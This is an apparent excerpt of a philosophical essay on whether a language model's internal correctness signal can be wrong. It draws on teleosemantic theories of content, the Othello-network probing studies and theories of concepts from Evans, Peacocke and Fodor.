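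*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen, explains how misrepresentation can mislead people who study the insides of neural networks. Suppose a network has an activation pattern that represents horses, and a picture of a cow at night activates it. Researchers usually look for a pattern that is active if and only if a horse is involved. This pattern fails that test because the network sometimes mistakes cows for horses, so the researchers may conclude that it stands for several unrelated things. Petersen adds that it is easy to judge a model's errors by an outside standard. When a language model writes that the earth is flat, readers call the sentence false, as they would if it appeared in Wikipedia, but it may be a successful prediction of the next token. Petersen wants a standard by which the model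 itself can be wrong, regardless of how anyone interprets its output.

### Functions and malfunctions

Dretske's definition of information requires certainty, so no signal can carry false information. In 1986 he added a second kind of meaning, which Feser (2010) explains with Dretske's example of a doorbell. If a wiring fault makes the bell ring, people still take the ringing to mean that someone has pressed the button, because a doorbell's function is to signal that. People give doorbells this function, but Dretske suggested that biological needs can give functions to parts of organisms without anyone intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls a theory "teleological" if it holds that content depends at least partly on functions.

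Wentworth and Petersen credit the philosopher Ruth Millikan with the standard account of where such functions come from. Hearts exist because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive. They also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function because the noise didn't help anything survive. Hearts that pump also thump, so correlation alone wouldn't show which of the two is the function. A heart that stops is still supposed to pump, which is why we can say something has gone wrong with it.

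The usual example of a representation with a function comes from frogs. A frog flicks its tongue at almost any small dark thing that moves across its view. In a pond this is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter rolls past. Flies and pellets cause the same activity in its brain, so on a simple causal theory the activity means *fly or pellet*, and the frog makes no mistake. On the standard view that *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) describes, the activity's function is to carry information about flies, because doing so helped ancestral frogs to multiply. Snapping at pellets never fed a frog, so it doesn't explain why frogs have the mechanism. Activity set off by a pellet therefore misrepresents the pellet as a fly.

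A state can have such a function and still be wrong most of the time. A rabbit that bolts at every shadow is usually in no danger, but escaping one hawk makes up for many false alarms. This is a problem for Dretske, because the rabbit's alarm never made the presence of a hawk certain, as his account of indication requires. *Indication and adaptation* (Godfrey-Smith, 1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though in a way that points towards a better theory. If unreliable states can have functions, then a low AUC doesn't show that a signal means something other than *correct*, since the signal may mean *correct* but track correctness poorly.

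### What the frog gets wrong

Fodor objected in 1990 that an animal's evolutionary history does not fully determine what its internal signals represent. Most of the small dark things that moved past ancestral frogs were flies, and flies were food, so natural selection favoured snapping at flies, at food and at dark specks alike. Teleological theories differ on which of these the frog's signal represents.

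Millikan works out what a state means by looking at its consumer, which is whatever uses the state, rather than the producer that generates it. David Papineau illustrates this in *Teleosemantics* with vervet monkeys, which respond to a leopard alarm by running up trees, to an eagle alarm by looking up and to a snake alarm by looking down. An alarm is true when the listeners' response suits their situation, so the leopard alarm means that there is a leopard, even if a rustling bush often sets it off. In the frog, the tongue and the stomach use the state, and they succeed only if what the frog catches is food, so the state means *food* and is wrong about the pellet.

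Karen Neander looks at the producer instead. As Collier explains in *Seeing Past Causes*, her theory is that a state of a simple, non-conceptual kind means F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, but cannot respond to nutritional value. For Neander, the state therefore means that something small, dark and moving is there. It is correct about the pellet, even though the frog gets no meal, but would be wrong if an injury triggered it when nothing was there.

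Nicholas Shea proposes that a system's task functions determine which of its behaviours count as successes, and that correct representation helps to explain those successes. A task function is an output that the system produces in response to a range of inputs and conditions, and that a designer intended or that evolution, learning or survival has stabilised. The frog's task is to feed itself, and the most direct explanation of its success is that there was food where its tongue went.

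Dretske was more hesitant. He discussed marine bacteria with tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere, these magnets guide the bacteria down along the earth's magnetic field, away from the oxygen near the surface, which is poisonous to them. Someone with a bar magnet can lead the bacteria up into the oxygen, which kills them. It is unclear whether the internal magnets have then misrepresented where the oxygen is or correctly indicated the direction of the local field. Dretske thought a creature clearly represents the more distant thing, in this case the oxygen, only if it has several ways of detecting it and can learn new ones.

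| Theory | What the frog's state means | Is it wrong about a pellet? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Unsettled, if the frog has only one way of detecting flies | Unsettled |
| Millikan | Food | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Shea | Whatever best explains successful feeding, probably food | Probably |

Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to answer Fodor's objection and reports a consensus that none of their answers is convincing.

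Millikan's and Neander's theories also disagree about the correctness signal. Suppose that when the signal is low, later layers make the model check its work. Checking helps when the answer is wrong, so on Millikan's theory a low signal means *wrong*. Neander's theory requires something that is supposed to cause the signal. An answer's being wrong is an odd sort of cause, especially in arithmetic, and an inconsistency between two steps of the working is a better candidate. Collier contrasts Neander's theory with one on which the state's function is to covary with F. That theory fits arithmetic better, since a signal can covary with correctness even if correctness doesn't cause anything.

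### What training can select for

Training a neural network resembles natural selection in the respect that matters most to these theories, because it strengthens what helped. Each step moves the weights so that the total penalty, L, falls. Suppose the later layers ignored the component of an activation h along the probe's direction w. Then changing that component, and nothing else, would leave the penalty the same:

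∂L/∂(w·h) = 0

If the model never used the signal, training would not tend to sharpen or preserve it for the information it carries. The signal might still exist as a by-product, as the thump of a heart is a by-product of pumping blood. So a state can acquire the function of indicating correctness only if the model used it at some stage of training. The mixed results on whether models use the signal therefore also bear on whether it can be wrong.

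The penalty in pretraining is −log p for each token, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and this formula has no term for truth. Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that a model with only this training has a purely linguistic function, and so represents words and their statistics but not the things the words stand for. Such a model might answer that Richard I was king of England before John because it represents the succession, or because it represents that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. Butlin preferred the second explanation, partly because one would expect such a model to repeat common misconceptions.

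In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory reaches a similar conclusion about word embeddings, a simpler technology that assigns a list of numbers to each word. Mallory applies a theory that, like Millikan's, bases a representation's content on the system that uses it, and argues that these lists describe facts about the contexts in which words appear.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more optimistic in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026). A network that learns only from lists of moves in a board game may come to track the board because this helps it predict legal moves. Its internal states then plausibly have the function of tracking the board. Ordinary text might have a similar effect, because the same fact can be described in many ways and it is often more efficient for a model to encode the fact once than to encode each description. They make this argument tentatively and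 think it works best in domains with strict rules.

Their main argument concerns later training on human ratings. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers for accuracy, and an algorithm makes the answers they choose more probable. Internal states that helped produce accurate answers persist because they carried information about the world, so they gain the function of carrying it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this contact with the world comes entirely through people, but people depend on each other in the same way for much of what they know. For example, most people can think about enriched uranium even though they have never been near it.

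Grindrod objects in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) that fine-tuning is not the reason language models are so impressive, and that it would be odd if such a marginal procedure determined whether their states are about the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* replies that impressiveness is a separate matter. A simple animal can have states that are about the world without doing anything impressive, and a little training can introduce a new standard of success. This reply seems right, but it leaves open what the new standard is.

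*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) argues instead that activations in pretrained models represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the related argument that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply text and ratings, and that those people can easily distort these truths.

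When a program checks the answers, the reward doesn't depend on what anyone believes about a particular answer. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so apart from bugs, a proof passes exactly when it is correct. Unit tests are less strict, because a program that gives the expected outputs for the tested inputs and nonsense for all others would still earn the full reward. Training on tests might therefore select for a state that indicates that a program passes the tests rather than that it is correct.

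Even a perfect checker would not automatically give any state the function of indicating correctness. Rewarding correct answers selects for whatever produces them, such as a state that tracks which company makes the Volvo B58. A state that tracks whether the answer is correct helps only if the model can use it. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and "I don't know" scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering scores 2p − 1 on average. Answering then beats saying "I don't know" only when p is above one half, so a state that indicates p is useful. If a wrong answer also scores 0, saying "I don't know" never scores better than answering, and the state doesn't help the model decide whether to answer. It could still help during long reasoning, where a model that detects an error can go back before giving its final answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument therefore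 applies more directly to states about uranium than to a correctness signal, which needs training that rewards a model for admitting ignorance or correcting mistakes.

### A question most people get wrong

Reno, Nevada, is more than two degrees of longitude west of San Diego, California, because the California coast slants to the southeast. Most people say Reno is east of San Diego, because Nevada is east of California. Suppose a model also answers "east" and its correctness signal is high. The answer is wrong, but whether the signal is wrong too depends on the function that training gave it.

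| Training | What the signal indicates | Is a high signal for "east" wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction, if it selects only for word statistics | What people usually write | No |
| Human ratings, on the view in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | What people believe | No |
| Human ratings, on Coelho Mollo and Millière's view | What is true | Yes |
| Reward from a program that checks longitudes | What is true, if the program's data are right | Yes |

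Training a model to predict the next word can discourage true answers here. Suppose the true answer is "west", but 90 percent of the relevant text says "east". A model that gives "east" a probability of 0.9 and "west" 0.1 has an average penalty of 0.33 on that word (using natural logarithms). A model that reverses the two probabilities has an average penalty of 2.08.

This doesn't quite prove Butlin's point, because the model also has to predict atlases and tables of longitudes. A state that distinguished facts from common mistakes could help it predict both the atlas and the quiz forum. But pretraining would reward that state for helping to predict what each source contains, so the signal could be high for the answer "east" on a quiz forum without being wrong.

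Which states human ratings strengthen depends a lot on how the raters work. If they answer from memory, they will prefer "east". Suppose they are right about 950 of 1,000 questions. A state that tracked the truth perfectly would match their choices 950 times, while one that tracked their beliefs perfectly would match all 1,000. Given the raters' beliefs, the truth doesn't help explain which states the ratings strengthened. This supports the ICML paper's view, as does the comparison with frogs. A pellet looks like a fly but doesn't feed the frog, so the difference affects natural selection, whereas ratings from memory don't depend on whether the answer a rater believes is actually true.

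Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that developers ask raters to judge accuracy, so a rater who prefers "east" is doing the job badly. Shea's definition gives this reply some support, because a designer's intention can make an output a task function. If the task is to give accurate answers, the model has failed at it even if raters preferred its answer. Raters may also look at a map before they choose. Their beliefs then depend on where the cities are, so *true* is as hard to separate from *believed by raters* as *fly* is from *food* in the frog's case.

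The belief account also has trouble with errors that everyone shares. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, points out that there may be no colours, in which case our experiences of colour would be wrong in the same way every time. She argues that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have difficulty allowing for this possibility. If a correctness signal were about raters' beliefs, it could never be wrong merely because all the raters were. The problem is easier to handle if one signal serves many questions and truth explains why it was useful in most of them. The signal can then be about truth and still be wrong about Reno every time.

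The ICML paper has the stronger case when raters judged answers from memory, and Coelho Mollo and Millière have the stronger case when raters or programs consulted something other than opinion. A typical chatbot's training mixes the two, so its signal may have no single function that matches either "true" or "believed". Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that the contents of a model's states are partly or wholly "alien", because training can favour distinctions that people have no use for. In that case, every label the researchers tried would be wrong, even if the signal had a content of its own.

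### Functions that come from users

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* bases the standard on a model's present use, not its training. If people design, deploy or use a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, even if it learned only to predict text. Each component's function is whatever it contributes to this, even if nobody knows the component exists. Roman builders wanted concrete that would last in seawater. They didn't know that certain minerals made their concrete last by forming plates that resist fracture, but the paper holds that forming these plates was still the minerals' function. Likewise, if a signal helps a chatbot answer accurately by indicating which answers are correct, then indicating this is the signal's function, and a high signal for "east" is an error.

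The paper's main argument is that interpretability researchers usually want to know how a component contributes to the work people now use the model for, so that they can predict and fix its failures. This is a fair description of much of the field. But Butlin held that such functions do not determine content, because contents help to explain a system's behaviour by pointing to dispositions that an earlier process shaped, and a use found afterwards had no part in shaping them. Deployment functions also change with the user. If a novelist uses the same model to write dialogue for a confident fool, a high signal for "east" might be doing what it is supposed to do. The standard also comes from the people who use the model, so it is not the kind Petersen was asking for.

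### Repairing the output

Errors can also be studied by experiment, as Millière and Buckner describe for grammatical number. Suppose a model reads a sentence with a singular subject and wrongly continues with a plural verb. Researchers first check whether a probe classifies the activation as plural. If it does, they shift the activation towards the values that the probe classifies as singular, without changing the other information. If the model now produces a singular verb, this is some evidence that it had misrepresented the subject as plural and that this caused the mistake.

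The check can also show that a wrong output did not come from a misrepresentation. When Gemma gave "BMW" as the maker of the Volvo B58, the probe scored that answer as an error. If that score reflects a state with the function of indicating correctness, the state correctly indicated that "BMW" was wrong, and the mistake came from how the rest of the model used the state or failed to use it. The answer about Milne is a better candidate for misrepresentation, because it was wrong and the probe scored it as correct.

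The expected result is less obvious when the experiment is applied to correctness. The later layers can choose the verb from a singular value, but they can't get the right answer from a low correctness signal alone. Lowering the signal for "east" should therefore make the model withdraw or check its answer. It might then say "west", because there is only one alternative here, but in general repairing the signal need not produce a correct answer.

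Suppose the model gives up "east" when researchers lower its signal. If the signal means *true*, they have corrected a false value, but if it means *most people would accept this*, they have replaced an accurate value with a false one that happened to improve the answer. The intervention and the result are the same in both cases, so researchers can't say the original value was wrong unless they already know what the signal was supposed to indicate. A successful repair also doesn't show that the signal had any content. A baker can fix pale bread by turning up the oven, even though the earlier temperature wasn't false about anything.

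Millière and Buckner accept this limitation. Harding made a similar test a condition for representation, but they follow Chalmers in using it to check a theory of content, not to determine content. Once a theory has set the standard of correctness, the test can show whether the model makes mistakes because the state is wrong by that standard.

### A signal without a history

Theories that base functions on past selection face an objection from a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, creates an exact copy of him. As *What really lives in the swamp?* (2025) presents the objection, this Swampman would answer questions thoughtfully, which is as clear a case of representation as there could be. But he has no history of selection, so on these theories nothing in his head represents anything.

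*The Vector Grounding Problem* adapts the case to language models. Suppose a computer sets an untrained model's weights at random and they happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. Both models would give the same answers and the same results under every probe and intervention. Yet only the trained model's states would be about the world, and only its correctness signal could be wrong. In a second version, pretraining alone happens to give one model the weights that another reached only after training on human ratings. The first model's states would have whatever contents pretraining can supply, but none that depend on ratings.

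Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no content at the moment he appears. Shea uses content to explain why a system succeeds or fails, and nothing has yet made some of Swampman's outputs count as successes. This changes once his behaviour begins to help him survive or he begins to learn from feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise think that a brief period of fine-tuning would begin to give the lucky model's states functions. The claim that Swampman's states have no content at first is less strange if the theory concerns representation in the sense cognitive scientists need, which is how *What really lives in the swamp?* understands Shea's and Neander's aims. Scientists don't have to explain the successes of a creature with no past, and intuitions about such a creature may be a poor guide to what their explanations require.

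Unlike Swampman, real models have a history, because every copy of a model's weights comes from a file that training produced. But researchers often don't know what the raters were told, which answers they looked up or what a checker rewarded. If content depends on these details, experiments on the finished model alone can't settle whether its correctness signal is wrong about Reno.

Some proposals avoid this dependence on the past. A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* suggests that the horse pattern is mistaken about the cow if it leads the observer to make bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. Buckner proposes that a representation is about whatever the agent's own error correction tends to make it indicate better over time. If a model's signal for "east" falls when it reads the two cities' longitudes, the model would be correcting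 itself towards the facts, whereas if the signal falls only when it reads that most people say "west", it would be correcting itself towards opinion. Buckner's theory is harder to apply to a model whose weights no longer change, since a correction it makes in one conversation is usually gone by the next.

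## Whether the signal amounts to an internal model

A correctness signal may not be part of an internal model, even if the signal can be wrong. The parts of an internal model mirror the relations among things in some domain, as bees' dances mirror the places around the hive. The system must also succeed partly because of this match.

The standard example of an internal model in an animal comes from the rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. It contains place cells, each most active when the rat is in a particular spot, and the cells for neighbouring spots tend to be strongly connected. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes proposals that the rat uses this network to find the shortest route to a goal before setting off. If the connections matched the layout of the rat's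 surroundings badly, the rat would choose worse routes.

### Why a match is not enough

Philosophers call a match of this kind a structural correspondence. It requires a way, f, of pairing internal states with things in the domain, so that an internal relation R holds between two states exactly when an external relation S holds between their partners:

R(x, y) if and only if S(f(x), f(y))

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman, criticising Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world, showed that a structural correspondence always exists if there are enough states. For example, if three activations score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 on some probe, we can pair them with Oslo, Rome and Cairo so that a higher score means further north, or with three siblings so that a higher score means older. The same method works for any relation, because a relation is mathematically just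 a set of pairs. We can choose any pairing of states with things and then define R as holding between whichever states have related partners.

Fixing the pairing and the relation in advance makes a match much harder to get. Suppose the state that occurs when a model reads "Oslo" has to stand for Oslo, and cities further north have to get higher scores. Ten random scores would then put ten cities in the right order about once in 3.6 million tries. But a probe fitted to those ten cities could put them in almost any order, so the order is only impressive if it holds for other cities.

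Even then, the match might be of no use to the system. Shea therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence, and Williams adopts this condition and divides it into two requirements. First, later processing must be sensitive to the internal relation. If the neurons in someone's brain differed slightly in colour, their hues might mirror something, but no process in the brain responds to hue. Second, the match must help to explain the system's success. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and the frog might use the distances in its brain to catch flies, but their match with the asteroids would not help to explain how it catches them.

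### The Othello network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known candidate for an internal model in a neural network in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small network, built like a language model, on 20 million games of Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the player then flips the trapped discs. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as "C5", and learned to predict the next one. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, down from 93 percent.

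Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. At the network's best layer, a probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7 percent of squares, compared with 26 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. They also changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

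*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the idea of an internal board by comparing the network to a crow that overhears a game and calls out legal moves. Someone looks at the crow's perch and finds two kinds of seed arranged in a grid that shows the current position. Li and colleagues' intervention is like moving one seed and hearing the crow call out moves that fit the new arrangement.

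Linear probes had failed, however, with error rates above 20 percent, so the more powerful probe might itself have been computing the board, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. The network codes a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Working out the colour also requires knowing whose turn it is, and a linear probe's weighted sum can't combine the two facts to give the colour. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached about 99.6 percent accuracy at the best layer. Adding a direction learned by one of these probes to the activations changed the predicted moves as effectively as the earlier, more complicated method.

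Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends judging such scores by where they fall between a floor, the score achievable from simple inputs, and a ceiling, the score achievable from the full input. This method applies roughly to these accuracies. The floor is 61.8 percent, the accuracy of guessing each square's most likely state at each stage of the game, and the ceiling is 100 percent because the moves determine the board. The probe for "mine" and "yours" covers about 99 percent of the distance from floor to ceiling, while a linear probe for black and white, at 75 percent accuracy, covers about 35 percent.

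Later studies found that the network works out the board in an untidy way. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier finding about a neuron that pushes the internal board towards "B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent" when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This is often right, but it fails if the discs on B4 and C4 belong to the player about to move and D4 is empty, because then nothing traps them. Other parts of the network have to outweigh the mistake. Singh and colleagues also found that short sets of rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. When they switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal, the move lost nearly all its probability in only 8 percent of cases, so the network must have other ways of finding it. That was still about ten times as often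 as when a different pattern made the move legal.

Millière and Buckner describe the result as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent method. Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed which moves were legal before it had computed the whole board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) retrained an Othello network to output the board and found that it often recovered only "enough of" the board to determine the legal moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested models trained on board games against opponents designed to expose inconsistencies, and for most models at least one opponent succeeded nearly every time.

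The Othello network could still have an internal board despite these findings, because local rules that sometimes conflict can together produce a board accurate enough to use. But these rules affect how far the board can be trusted in unusual positions. The network therefore meets the minimal definition of an internal model, at least for ordinary games, but probably not a stricter one that requires global consistency. Millière and Buckner also point out that there is no evidence that the network plans by using its board to play out possible futures, as the rat may do with its map.

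In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) counts a system as understanding a property of a domain if it has an adequate internal model that supports reliable predictions. He calls this understanding "fractured" when the model's variables differ from the domain's natural ones and its competence is spread over local fragments, and argues that this is typical of neural networks.

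### From board games to language

Language models contain correspondences too. Williams discusses an experiment in which words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. But people also use the words for similar colours in similar sentences. The model may therefore exploit a match between its activations and patterns in text, and the activations may match the colours only because the text does.

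Williams proposes a test using capital cities. Texts often mention Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, although neither city is the capital. Researchers could adjust the arrangement of a model's activations to fit either the true capitals or the most common pairings, and see which change improves its performance more. Performance would mean how well the model predicts text if it was trained only on text, but could mean how accurately it answers questions if it was trained on human ratings.

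The closest experiment Williams describes was about location. When researchers pushed two models' activations away from the values that a probe associated with a city's true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations towards those values helped only slightly. The researchers did not compare this with a rival structure in the text. Accuracy was also arguably the wrong measure, because both models had been trained only to predict text. Williams concludes that language models might well represent the world through structural correspondence, but that nobody has yet established that they do.

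In *From Task Structures to World Models* (2024), Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul grant language models "instrumental" knowledge, which comes from learning to generate the next word, and ask how far it includes the "worldly" knowledge that people have through structured models of their surroundings. An animal could also have the first kind without the second. For example, a rat could learn to get food by turning left twice and then right, without having a map that would tell it what to do if someone blocked the second turning. Similarly, training could teach a language model when to withdraw an answer without giving it any model of what makes answers wrong.

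### What a correctness score could mirror

A score that only separates right answers from wrong ones has very little structure that could mirror anything. A score that rises with the chance that an answer is right mirrors an order, but a fuel gauge does that too. The few dimensions that Cho and colleagues found could hold more structure, though nobody knows what they would mirror.

A signal with few possible values can still be part of an internal model. One square of the Othello board has only three values, but it belongs to a model because of its relations to the other 63 squares. A correctness signal could likewise be one variable in a larger model, if it is suitably related to other variables.

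The signal may depend on a model of the world. Suppose a language model has stored the fact that Volvo makes the B58 bus, and researchers change only that fact, replacing Volvo with Scania. If the correctness score for "Volvo" then falls and the score for "Scania" rises, the signal comes from comparing the answer with the stored fact. That would be a substantial finding, but it would still be misleading to call the signal part of the model of buses, because it tracks whether an answer agrees with that model rather than representing a fact about buses.

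### A model of the system's own competence

Another possibility is a model of what the system itself can do. Its variables would include the topic, the available tools and the time allowed for reasoning, and it would have to capture how these interact:

| Change | Predicted success should rise for | Predicted success should barely change for |
|---|---|---|
| A calculator becomes available | Multiplying two 12-digit numbers | An obscure actor's birthday |
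| Web search becomes available | An obscure actor's birthday | Multiplying two 12-digit numbers |
| More time to reason | A logic puzzle | An obscure actor's birthday |

A signal for familiarity would stay the same in all these cases, since a search tool doesn't change how well known the actor is. A signal that rose for every question whenever the prompt mentioned a tool would reflect general optimism. The best evidence for an internal model would be that the signal makes correct predictions for new combinations of topic and tool, and that the system uses those predictions, for example by searching when it is unlikely to answer correctly from memory.

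The evidence so far covers only parts of this. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe carried over from trivia to cities and birth years but not to mathematics, which suggests its direction is not part of a general model of competence. Lugoloobi and colleagues varied effort, and their probes' AUC fell when the model reasoned for longer. But AUC would stay the same if longer reasoning raised every prediction equally, so AUC can't be used to tell whether the predictions rose with the model's success rate.

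The most encouraging result comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. The predicted chance of knowing rose when the prompt included relevant source material or a hint for a mathematics problem. But the predictions generalised only partly to new kinds of task, where they were often poorly calibrated. The models may have learned that helpful-looking text goes with success, which is a useful rule but a small part of a model of competence. The Othello network shows that enough such rules could amount to a model if together they predicted correctly across the whole range of cases.

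### Models without concepts, and concepts without models

An internal model doesn't seem to require concepts. The Othello network tracks whose disc is on each square, but there is no sign that it could apply "mine" to anything else. A rat can find its way home using an internal map even if it can't think about places in general or wonder whether its map is wrong.

Whether a concept requires an internal model depends on what concepts are. If they are word-like items in the head, as Fodor held, an item could mean "wrong" without belonging to any structure that mirrors a domain. If concepts are abilities, having the concept of a correct answer probably takes at least a small model of how questions, answers and facts are related, in which the facts determine whether an answer is correct. A child who only compares sums with an answer key has a model that leaves out the facts, so she can't make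 sense of the suggestion that the key is wrong.

On that view, even a rich model of competence would not be enough. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) argues that world models are not enough to show that AI systems understand things as people do, and the same caution applies here. A system might accurately predict its own errors for every topic and tool, and use those predictions to decide when to search, yet be unable to apply "wrong" to a user's answer or to one of its own predictions.

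## Whether the signal combines with other thoughts as a concept does

The schoolchild who can apply "wrong" to a street map as well as to a sum can also think that if the sum is wrong, so is the total at the bottom of the page. Each of these thoughts combines the same idea of being wrong with different things. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many theorists call something a concept only if it can recombine freely in this way. This requirement goes beyond representation, because a state could track correctness, affect a model's output and sometimes be mistaken without ever combining with anything.

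### What having a concept takes

Gareth Evans introduced this requirement in 1982 as the generality constraint. He held that anyone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F, for every other property G and thing b they have an idea of. A thinker with ideas of 100 things and 50 properties could then have 5,000 simple thoughts. Someone who could think "the sum is wrong" and "the map is long", but not "the map is wrong", would apparently have each thought as an unstructured whole.

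In *Varieties of the generality constraint*, Clapp and Duhau point out that Evans left open what counts as being able to have a thought, what counts as having it, and how many of the recombinations a thinker must manage. Evans excluded combinations such as "Caesar is prime", in which the property doesn't suit the subject, and conceded that the constraint might only be "an ideal". Elisabeth Camp argued in 2004 that such combinations should count. People can work out what would follow if Caesar were a prime number, and they use similar inferences to interpret metaphors like Macbeth's "Life's but a walking shadow". Camp sees no good reason to deny that these sentences can be true or false.

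Other philosophers think that even Evans's version is too strong. Charles Travis objects that if having a thought requires grasping what would make its recombinations true, ordinary people have few thoughts. Peter Carruthers requires only some of the recombinations, and *The generality of particular thought* (2010) defends a weaker version of the constraint. Clapp and Duhau observe that the weaker versions are more plausible but have fewer interesting consequences. For correctness, an intermediate requirement seems fair. A model might have the concept even if it could not make sense of "the number seven is correct", but probably not if it could apply it only to its own trivia answers.

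It isn't obvious how an activation could meet even this moderate version. A fuel gauge can indicate only how full its own tank is. A correctness signal would have the same limit if it only ever concerned the answer the model was processing at that moment. But a language model keeps a separate list of numbers for every token. When it reads two answers in one prompt, it could have a high score at the tokens of one and a low score at the tokens of the other, and later layers could use attention to read both. The position would then serve as the subject and the direction as the predicate. Researchers could test this by swapping the two scores and asking the model which answer was right. Even a positive result would cover only answers that appear in the text, and not the ones meant in a thought like "Most of the answers I gave at school were wrong."

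Christopher Peacocke explains concepts by what a thinker must do to possess them. Fodor, in *Having Concepts*, quotes Peacocke's condition for the concept of conjunction, which is that the thinker must find three kinds of step "primitively compelling", and must do so because of their form:

1. from "p and q" to "p"
2. from "p and q" to "q"
3. from "p" together with "q" to "p and q"

A similar condition for the concept of a correct answer might include the inference from "Volvo Buses makes the B58" to "'Volvo Buses' is a correct answer to 'Who makes the B58?'", and the reverse inference. An activation could separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly without meeting this condition, because separating answers doesn't require making these inferences.

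"Because of their form" could mean that the form causes the thinker to accept a step, or that the form is the thinker's reason for accepting it, and Fodor argues that neither reading works. An intervention on a language model could show that the form of an inference causes the model to accept it. But if the form has to be the model's reason, the model must already recognise "p and q" as a conjunction, which seems to require the concept that the condition was supposed to explain.

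Fodor himself thinks that having a concept doesn't consist in any ability to sort things or draw inferences. To have the concept of a dog, he says, is just to be able to think about dogs "as such". If dogs were the only things that barked, someone who had only the concept of a barker could still sort dogs from everything else, so this sorting wouldn't show that they had the concept of a dog. Asking how they would sort things in other circumstances helps here, but it can't separate the concept of a triangle from that of a three-sided figure, because every possible triangle is also a three-sided figure. Fodor concludes that only sorting dogs *as dogs* would show that someone has the concept, and that this presupposes the concept.

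Fodor also rejects the view that concepts are made up of inferences. If every inference a person draws about dogs were part of the concept of a dog, no two people would share it, since nearly everyone has some odd belief about dogs. If only some were, a theory would have to explain which ones, and Fodor thinks nobody has managed to.

Fodor's other argument is about combination. He invents a bird, the night-flying bluebird. People recognise blue things best in daylight and night-fliers at night, so someone could be good at recognising both but bad at recognising night-flying bluebirds. Yet anyone who can think about blue things, birds and flying at night can think about a night-flying bluebird. Fodor concludes that a concept can't be an ability to recognise things, because such abilities don't combine as thoughts do. Similarly, a model might detect errors best in short answers, and this might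 not help it find errors in long proofs. For Fodor, that wouldn't show that the model was unable to think of a long proof as wrong. The failure of Poulis and colleagues' probes on longer lists is therefore weaker evidence against the signal being a concept on his view than on one that takes concepts to be abilities.

Fodor's position is called atomism because it lets a thinker have one concept without having any particular others. A concept's link to its object, which Fodor explains by asymmetric dependence, settles only what the concept is about. Fodor also takes concepts to be word-like items that combine into thoughts, and considers it a psychological law that a mind able to think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. So for Fodor too, a state with the right link to correctness would not be a concept if it never became part of a thought.

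| Account | What a correctness signal would have to do |
|---|---|
| Evans | Combine with ideas of many different answers, which must combine with other properties in turn |
| Peacocke | Lead the model to accept certain inferences about correctness because of their form |
| Fodor | Be a part of the model's thoughts and have the right causal link to correctness |

The experiments described so far bear mostly on Fodor's causal link. The transfer from equations to cities, for example, is evidence about what the signal tracks, but not evidence that the model draws any inference about correctness.

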